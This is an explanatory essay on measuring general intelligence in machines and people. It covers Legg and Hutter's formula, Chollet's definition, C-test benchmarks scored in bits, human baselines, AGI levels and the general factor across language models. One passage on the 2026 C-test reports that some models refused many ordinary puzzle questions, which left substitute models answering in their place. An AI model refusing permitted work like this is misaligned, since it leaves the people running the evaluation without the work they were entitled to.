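Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to find a program that describes the environment and rule out every shorter one. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do. A search can find a short program, but it can't in general prove it is the shortest.

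Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that accounts for running time. Legg and Veness worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building a practical test is "not straightforward".

The weights also depend on the reference machine, a deeper difficulty that approximation wouldn't remove. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 bit and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. A then scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475 and B scores 0.6/2 + 1.0/8 = 0.425. Another reference machine may have a shorter program for the second environment, which would increase that environment's weight and could put B ahead.

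| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/8 | 0.475 | 0.425 | A |
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.550 | B |
| 1/8 and 1/2 | 0.2125 | 0.575 | B |

In the second row, shortening one program by a single bit changes whether A or B ranks higher. If A is a person and B is a machine, whether the machine has caught up depends on the choice of programming language.

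A well-known theorem shows that switching between two reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because either machine can run a program that imitates the other. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for a long string whose complexity is a million bits, but it can change a weight by a factor of about a million, because the weights are powers of two.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if everyone used simple reference machines. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the problem is without that restriction. The paper starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as pressing one button forever, and constructs a reference machine that gives almost all the weight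 to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With weights of this kind, the agent that keeps pressing the button can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A person who soon tried another button would also score badly. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

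These machines are contrived, and one could reasonably reply that nobody would choose them, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One candidate rule would allow only machines that a reference machine can imitate with a short program. But as Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody still has to choose that reference machine.

Since every weight is positive, a machine that improves in some environments and gets worse in none still scores higher whichever reference machine we use. But we usually have to agree on a set of weights before we can say that it has overtaken people.

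### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that what matters is how an agent acquired its abilities, which Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't take into account. He observes that developers can give a program almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because much of the intelligence that produced its skill belonged to the programmers.

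Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure has four main ingredients: the scope of tasks under consideration, the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and the "generalisation difficulty", which is how far a task departs from what the system has already met. In simplified form, he averages the following quantity over the tasks in the scope:

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

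Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. The first scores 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005, one-fiftieth of the first. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary exam.

When developers add training examples that resemble a test, a language model's score rises, but so does its experience, and the test differs less from what the model was trained on. Its intelligence in Chollet's sense may stay the same or fall. The gap between humans and machines on ordinary tests could close completely while the gap in learning efficiency stayed wide.

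The size of that gap is less obvious. Language models read far more text than any person could, which makes people look like much more efficient learners. But LeCun's byte count, which includes everything a child sees, supports the opposite conclusion. Chollet's definition counts only information that bears on the task, so neither comparison settles the question, and the relevant information is hard to measure in a child or a model. People also inherit knowledge from evolution. Chollet tried to account for this in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by relying only on assumptions close to those people are born with. He intended it to measure a human-like form of intelligence, a more modest aim than ranking every possible mind.

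Legg and Hutter had considered definitions that include efficiency and rejected them. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they were objecting to counting computational efficiency, and their own formula already rewards an agent for learning quickly from data. Their main disagreement with Chollet is over how to treat what a system knows at the start. Their formula gives full credit to an agent with useful built-in knowledge, while Chollet's divides by that knowledge.

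*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on Chollet's puzzles differ in computing efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. This finding is based on the cost of running the systems, so it doesn't show how much they had to learn first.

Other critics question whether learning efficiency is the whole of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, since we would hesitate to call an expert stupid just because she had studied for a long time. Aguilera Briones worries that tying the definition to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet's definition doesn't require that particular test, so this is more an objection to ARC than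 to the definition.

### Setting difficulty by theory

Neither formula comes with a test that measures it exactly. A more practical approach is to use the idea of the shortest program to set the difficulty of questions. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado did this in the late 1990s with the C-test, which looks much like part of an IQ test. The examinee continues a series of letters or fills in a missing one. Among the items Legg and Hutter reprint, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two series, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forwards two letters at a time, so the next letter is g.

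The number attached to each item is a version of Levin's Kt complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a program *p* that is ℓ bits long and runs for τ steps,

Kt = the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ τ among the programs that produce the answer.

The formula comes from a way of searching for a solution when we know nothing about it. We try all the short programs for a short time, then allow longer programs and more time, and so on. The search finds a program of ℓ bits that runs for τ steps within about 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. For example, the formula gives 20 bits for a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps. That corresponds to about a million steps of searching, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

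Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once we have found a program whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 20 bits, no program that runs for more than about a million steps can have a lower total, so we never have to wait for one that runs for ever. Kt also measures the difficulty of finding the answer, whereas K in Legg and Hutter's formula measures the complexity of the environment. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

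A sequence puzzle is only fair if it has one reasonable answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the C-test excludes this puzzle.

When people took the original test, it gave what Legg and Hutter call "intuitively reasonable results". In 2007, they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that the examinee only looks at sequences and never has to act.

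### The C-test with a language model as reference machine

The original C-test measured complexity on a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world, so none of its questions could depend on knowing the days of the week. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version replaces that computer with a language model. Instead of program length, it uses a phrase's length in bits, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the phrase. A phrase with a probability of 1/8 has a length of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A rule that is easy to put into ordinary words therefore takes few bits.

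Hernández-Orallo automated the production of items:

1. One language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and checks that it gives the same sequence every time.
2. The software shows more and more terms of the sequence until every rival rule it has found that fits those terms but continues differently costs clearly more than the intended one.
3. A smaller model, the reference machine, sees the same terms, and the software looks for the cheapest hint with which it can continue correctly.
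4. The difficulty of the item is the cost of that hint plus the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the reference machine generated on the way to its answer.

One item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four of the tastes. With the hint "basic tastes", the reference machine went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste and failed. With "5 basic tastes", it included umami and succeeded. That hint adds 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the reference machine used add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. The models that later took the test were right in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common wrong answer was also "sweet".

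Twelve language models took the test, from small open ones such as OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each had three attempts at every item, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five requested terms were right. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with three reference machines. In the table, a correlation of −1 means that success always falls as difficulty rises, and 0 means no such relation.

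| Reference machine | Items with a certified difficulty | Correlation between difficulty and success | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | −0.87 to −0.67 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | −0.88 to −0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | −0.75 to −0.19 |

The correlation of −0.79 is strong, particularly since the software set the difficulties without using the examinees' answers. A weak model can therefore rate how difficult questions will be for much stronger models, which could help designers replace benchmarks as they saturate.

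The result is weaker evidence for the theory behind the test. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, counting the characters in each sequence's lowest-Kt full description gives a correlation of −0.70, and leaving out the running time gives −0.78. Hernández-Orallo reports that the data don't clearly separate Kt from most of the other complexity measures. Kt had a larger advantage over counting characters when Phi-4-reasoning was the reference machine.

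Each examinee's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to one half, so ability is also measured in bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, has an ability of 143 bits. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the statistical method of Ho and colleagues, and their scores on the two measures have a correlation of 0.87.

### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

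Hernández-Orallo claims that ability measured in bits is on a ratio scale, so one system can be twice as able as another. If so, changing the reference machine should multiply every ability by the same number. His check supports this. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and for all three pairs of reference machines, the abilities fit a straight line through zero very well. He calls this "just an empirical check", and it covers only three small models that learned from much the same culture.

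Even if the check holds up, it doesn't settle what a ratio of abilities means. A model with an ability of 160 bits has twice the ability of a model with 80, but the corresponding searches differ by a factor of 2⁸⁰. The data don't show whether to call the first model twice as intelligent or a trillion trillion times as intelligent. The size of the search also depends on the reference machine. By the factor of 1.46, an ability of 100 bits under one machine becomes 146 under another, which makes the implied search 2⁴⁶ times as large. The bits may be a consistent unit for this test without being a unit of intelligence.

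Changing the reference machine affected the ranking much less than Leike and Hutter's result might suggest. For each pair of reference machines, the rank correlation between the twelve examinees' abilities was at least 0.92. A language model trained on human writing is a far more natural reference machine than one constructed to favour a single policy. Still, the difficulty values favour the model they come from to some extent. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning certified, each model's successes were better predicted by its own difficulty values than by the other's. The items are also in English and draw on Western culture.

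The test's results are least certain at the top of the scale, where it is meant to be most useful. Only 10 items have a difficulty above 190 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2 of them in most of its attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between 3 and 56 per cent. Some Anthropic models refused many of the questions, so Hernández-Orallo used versions that hand a refused question to another model. He estimates that the substitute supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so the ability measured for Fable 5.1 is partly the substitute's.

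A single number also hides a difference that Kelly would have insisted on, because two systems could have the same ability in bits, one because it knows more and the other because it reasons better. Some items mainly require knowledge, such as the order of the English kings, and others mainly require several steps of transformation. The models did worst on items with many transformations and little to recall.

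Hernández-Orallo states that he conducted no experiments with humans for the 2026 test, so only the twelve models have positions on its scale. He could track the progress of machines by giving the items to later models, but this wouldn't show whether the gap between machines and people had narrowed. The human results from the original C-test can't be used instead, because those people answered different items, with difficulties set using a different reference machine.

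This gap would be fairly easy to fill, because 51 sequences are few enough to give to a group of volunteers. The researchers would have to choose the group and decide whether its members could look things up. Someone good at spotting patterns who has never heard of umami would probably fail the item about tastes, but could pass it after a few seconds with a search engine.

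## Which humans the machine is compared with

People differ in almost anything a test can measure, so the choice of volunteers affects every human baseline, and "human level" covers a wide range of scores. Depending on the definition, a machine has to match the median adult, a well-educated adult, a professional, the best individual or a panel of people who pool their answers.

The gap between the median adult and a "well-educated adult" is larger than it sounds. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) gives census figures for American adults aged 25 and over in 2022. About 37 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and another 37 per cent had gone no further than high school, so the median adult had attended college without finishing a degree. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a machine to match "a well-educated adult". If that means someone with at least a bachelor's degree, and if test scores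 followed schooling exactly, the median person in this group would outscore about four fifths of all adults. Scores don't follow schooling that closely, but a machine could still match the median adult well before it met this definition.

The same machine score on a benchmark can be above one human standard and below another. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70 per cent. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing at random would score about 25 per cent. The table shows how often a majority in a group of specialists would choose the right answer if each had a 70 per cent chance of being right on any question and their mistakes were independent.

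| Human standard | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Somebody guessing | 25% |
| One typical specialist | 70% |
| Majority of three specialists | 78% |
| Majority of five specialists | 84% |
| Majority of nine specialists | 90% |

Romero and colleagues put the best language models at 85 to 88 per cent. On these figures, they have overtaken the typical specialist and a panel of five, but not a panel of nine. A real panel would gain less from voting, because specialists with similar training tend to find the same questions hard.

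Another way of pooling is to count a problem as solved if anybody in the group solves it. If ten people each independently have a 40 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of them succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The claim that humans can solve a benchmark's puzzles can then be true even though the typical person fails most of them.

The best human score is an awkward standard because it depends on how many people took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in a group of 100 people and 3.9 in a group of 10,000. A machine could therefore beat everyone in a study of 100 people and lose to dozens in a study of 10,000.

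### The levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes replacing the single threshold with a series of levels. It grades systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether that performance covers a narrow task or most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level |
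|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) |

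In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put the leading general systems, including ChatGPT, at level 1. They thought these systems were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most tasks.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a machine that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. This makes a given percentile much harder to reach than the same percentile of all adults. Suppose a share *s* of adults have a skill and everyone else does worse. A machine that outperforms a fraction *q* of the skilled people then outperforms 1 − *s*(1 − *q*) of all adults. If one adult in ten can program, a machine at the median of programmers is at the 95th percentile of all adults.

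Morris and colleagues called these grades approximate and had no measurements to support them. They proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks to include and how many of them a system must pass. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the same researchers proposed a way to make such measurements in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They would test a system on tasks covering ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems.

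The comparison group has also changed. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill being tested. The median member of that group probably can't program, so a machine could exceed the 2026 median at programming and still be far below the Competent level of 2023.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is, and another one in eleven is below the median on all ten. A machine exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore be more consistent across faculties than most people, but ten people in eleven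 would be better than it on at least one faculty.

### How researchers record human scores

Even if researchers choose the right group, they may measure it badly. Kevin Wei and colleagues argued in a 2025 review that human baselines need more rigour and transparency, and published recommendations and a reporting checklist. Their review, which Romero and colleagues cite, is the source for the faults in published baselines described earlier, such as small convenience samples.

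Small samples can easily produce errors as large as the gap researchers want to measure. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 people has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a recorded average of 70 per cent is compatible with a true average of about 63 to 77. If the people also answered easier questions than the machine did, even the direction of the gap may be wrong.

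Recruiting more people reduces random sampling error but doesn't make a sample representative. The original validation sample for the International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR), a set of free reasoning tests, contained nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries. Their average age was 26, most were students, and about three quarters lived in the United States.

A reader can allow for such differences only if the developer discloses them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI systems can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. The report should describe the resources participants had and any differences between their test and the machine's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports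 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and no report contained all of them.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose measuring every question by the share of the world's population that could answer it, so that "human level" doesn't depend on which group happened to take a test. They would then place both machines and groups of people on the resulting scale. They start from ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a method for rating what a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced it in 2025, and Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists a version that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

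ADeLe rates each question on 18 demands:

- eleven mental abilities, including attention, logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds
- knowledge of five areas, including the natural sciences and everyday life
- atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere
- volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete the task.

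A written guide describes each demand at levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. A question might describe Sally leaving a marble in a basket and Anne moving it to a box while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look for it. That question may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect, so the model seems to apply the guides much as people do.

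A machine's ability on a demand is the level of that demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. The calculation uses only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to reflect a lack of scientific knowledge than, say, a misreading of a long text. Adding harder questions to the set would lower the model's average score but barely change its ability.

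These levels describe the questions, but they don't give the number of people who can answer them. Romero and colleagues supply the missing link with the formula

L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L),

where *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world's population that succeeds and *B* is a base that sets how quickly success becomes rarer. At level 0 everyone succeeds, and each further level divides the share by *B*. ADeLe's original rule of thumb used a base of 10 for all 18 demands. Romero and colleagues found that no single base fits them all.

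They estimated the base for one group of demands at a time. They took the questions on which that demand was at least as high as any other, averaged the estimated difficulty (in powers of ten) at each level, and fitted a straight line. The slope for attention is 1.24, so each extra level makes success about 10^1.24, or 17, times rarer. For knowledge the base is 5.1. At level 3, about 1 person in 5.1³ = 133 would therefore succeed for knowledge, compared with 1 in 17³ = 4,913 for attention.

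| Demand | Base | People who succeed at level 3, from the base alone | The same, from the full fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,913 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 310 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 19 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
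| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

The last two columns differ because the formula with the base alone uses only the slope of each fitted line and assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, but most of the lines start somewhere else. Including the starting point brings the figure for attention much closer to the one for knowledge and makes level 3 in spatial reasoning far rarer. Both versions support the view that the same level can be rarer among people on one demand than on another, but a figure such as 1 in 4,913 is much less precise than it looks.

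For some demands, it is not even clear that higher levels are harder. Estimated difficulty fell as the rating for understanding other minds rose, probably because the tests contained too few examples at the higher levels. The rating for atypicality, which the table omits, explains only 12 per cent of the variation in average difficulty.

Romero and colleagues conclude that once the scales are comparable, current AI systems compare better with people on knowledge than on other demands. This is plausible, because the models are trained on far more text than any person could read. If they are right, a question set that rewards recall will make the gap look narrower than one that doesn't.

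### How well language models can estimate people

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues use five existing sources, and the people who took each test clearly differ from the world's population.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds at school in 57 countries | 64 in mathematics, reading and science |
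| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Children of about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR | Mainly young adults and students | 25 on series and verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 reasoning questions in two minutes |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of Britain and the United States | 401 in five subjects |

Language models extrapolate from these groups to everyone else. In one PISA question, a man's footprints are 0.80 metres apart, and the student must calculate his walking speed from a formula. In the PISA sample, 19 per cent succeeded. The model receives the question, this success rate and a description of the students. It then estimates what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, health, access to education and how much adults forget after leaving school.

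To test this approach, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the people in one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, where schoolchildren in different countries follow different curricula, the models' average errors were between 0.12 and 0.16. Using each country's own success rate without adjustment gave an error of 0.13, about the same as the best models. The unadjusted rates also ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83 with the true success rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

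Even the good result on ICAR came from an easier problem than estimating worldwide performance. Each subgroup was part of the larger group that the model had to estimate, and both consisted of people who had chosen to take the same test. Extrapolating from those people to the whole world is a much larger step, and no true figure exists to check the result against. On TIMSS, Romero and colleagues report an average error of 9 points for one model's worldwide estimates and of 43 to 45 points for the other four. Whatever they used as the correct answer, the first model's estimates must differ from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average for the same questions.

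The models' estimates were least accurate for the people about whom a world scale most needs information. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 for another group, which included Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco, Singapore and Finland, so the estimates there gave almost no indication of which questions would be hard. Romero and colleagues find this pattern somewhat reassuring because it shows that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it worked best.

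Small errors also matter more at high levels. If 0.75 per cent of people (1 in 133) can answer a question, it is at level 3 for knowledge. Overestimating that share by 3 percentage points would give 3.75 per cent (1 in 27), which is level 2. Errors on very hard questions may be smaller than the average error, but school exams and short reasoning tests contain few questions hard enough to check this.

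Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that measuring AI on a scale defined with the help of AI is circular. They reply that people can define a unit of length by the average human foot and then use it to measure other things. This is a good defence of choosing a convenient unit, but "1 person in 133 could answer this question" is a factual claim about people, which a language model can get wrong. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that language models standing in for people probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and human diversity. They would use the models for early screening and real participants for the final assessment, which seems sensible for world scales too.

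A world scale would still require a choice about whom to include. Romero and colleagues point out that the whole population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so a machine may reach that average more easily than the average of healthy, educated adults. They propose using the whole population only to set the scale, then showing where particular groups fall on it.

### A human standard that moves

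Average scores on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. This is the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Explanations include longer schooling, better nutrition and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles. Scores in some countries, including Norway, have since fallen.

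If average IQ scores rise by three points a decade, an average person today would score about 109 against norms from thirty years ago. A machine that scored 105 against those norms would appear to be above average but would be below today's average, which is one reason publishers update the norms of IQ tests. Over a single decade, though, the rise is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. That could determine whether a machine close to the human average had reached it, but it could hardly account for a large change in the gap during the 2020s.

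People's growing use of AI is likely to matter more. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use AI tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For example, when deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough, comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids would be more useful than comparing it with one who has none. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to test people and AI working together, as well as AI alone.

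The evidence on such teams is mixed. In one study that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people working with AI judged the quality of research evidence with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. In another study, adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. The most accurate system isn't necessarily the best partner, because people may find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

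When the people in a comparison can use AI tools, the gap measures how much a person adds to the machine. A person who copied every answer from the machine would get the machine's score, and one who corrected a few of its mistakes would do better. However much the machine improved, it would overtake them only if they rejected its correct answers. This comparison is useful for deciding how to organise work, but it can't show whether machines have caught up with unaided people.

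Unaided people are also becoming harder to test. Anyone who takes a test at home can consult a chatbot, and the human baseline then partly measures the chatbot's ability. Even under supervision, participants may be out of practice at tasks they now use AI for. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on whether language models can reduce people's creativity even after people stop using them. If that happens widely, the gap will narrow even if the machines don't improve.

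## Whether machine abilities rise and fall together

A single number for general ability is easier to defend if test-takers who do well on one test also tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at picturing how a shape looks when rotated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the typical correlation between people's scores on two tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

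### The general factor in people

To summarise many scores in one number, a researcher first expresses each score as a distance from that test's average, in standard deviations. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to another. This sum is the first principal component, and the share of all the variation that it captures shows how well one number can replace the full set of scores. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

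(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

In principal component analysis, the first component accounts for 8 per cent of the variation in scores if 12 tests are unrelated, and 54 per cent if they all correlate with one another at 0.5. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variation specific to each test, so it usually gives lower figures. In people, the general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

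The correlations between test scores don't require a single cause, such as the kind of mental energy to which Spearman attributed *g*. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes. If there were 1,000 processes and each test used 500 at random, any two tests would share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Twelve such tests would produce a general factor at least as strong as the one found in people, even though a typical process would contribute to only half the tests.

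Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. Reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that produces the pattern. In both Thomson's theory and mutualism, the pattern is real but no single capacity produces it.

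The general factor also describes how test-takers differ, not how much any of them can do. Van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson (2021) write in *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?* that research on intelligence mainly concerns differences between individuals, not cognitive functioning itself. If everyone's scores rose by 20 points, every correlation would stay the same. A strong general factor among language models would therefore justify summarising their differences in one number, but it wouldn't show how close any of them is to people.

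### The same analysis on language models

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Removing near-duplicates left 591 models. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, and grouped them using a standard theory of human abilities. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, well above the figure for humans.

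Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some contain thousands of questions, so luck hardly affects the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation falls to 0.63. The tests also cover a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability. Nine of the 12 come from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. But in people, verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range probably isn't the whole explanation.

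The choice of models is harder to correct for. Developers often make a new model by adjusting or merging existing ones, and models related in this way tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac chose their final sample partly by comparing model names, which can't identify all the related models. They also expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

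The study leaves open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. A model trained on more text will tend to know more history, medicine and law, and its scores on all three will rise together even if it is no better at solving unfamiliar problems. Krakauer describes the study as concluding that the factor reflects achievement, but the study's own conclusion is less firm. The tests can't settle the matter because none of them measures reasoning about new problems well.

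### Whether release dates explain the correlations

One objection is that later models are better at everything, so test scores would correlate even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. Suppose half the models date from 2023 and average 40 points on each of two tests, and the other half date from 2025 and average 80. If the two scores are unrelated within each year, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, they still correlate at 0.8 across all the models.

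Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tested this objection with 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. The first principal component captured 90 per cent of the variation in scores. To remove the effect of release date, he fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed the line. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77 per cent. That share is still well above 41 per cent, a level that randomly shuffled scores reach only about one time in twenty with this many models and benchmarks. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor,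 but far from all of it.

The larger study supports the same conclusion. Half of the models in the pool Ilić and Gignac sampled reached Hugging Face within about 100 days of one another, which leaves little time for a general rise in standards. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually be worse at most things. That general difference is real, but it may be due simply to the amount of computing power that went into each model.

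Krakauer considers his 77 per cent comparable with the 66 per cent from the larger study, but the two figures come from different methods. The results are closer than they look, because the 12 tests in the larger study had an average correlation of 0.73, and a first principal component would therefore have captured at least 75 per cent of the variance there too.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

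Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period.

| Period | First component, four benchmarks | Models | First component, five benchmarks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% | 3 | too few models | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% | 8 | 92% | 7 |
| April to September 2024 | 80% | 7 | 77% | 7 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% | 4 | too few models | |

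He concludes that general ability in this sense rose while every developer was building larger versions of much the same system, then fell as they specialised. The last period begins when reasoning models arrive, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

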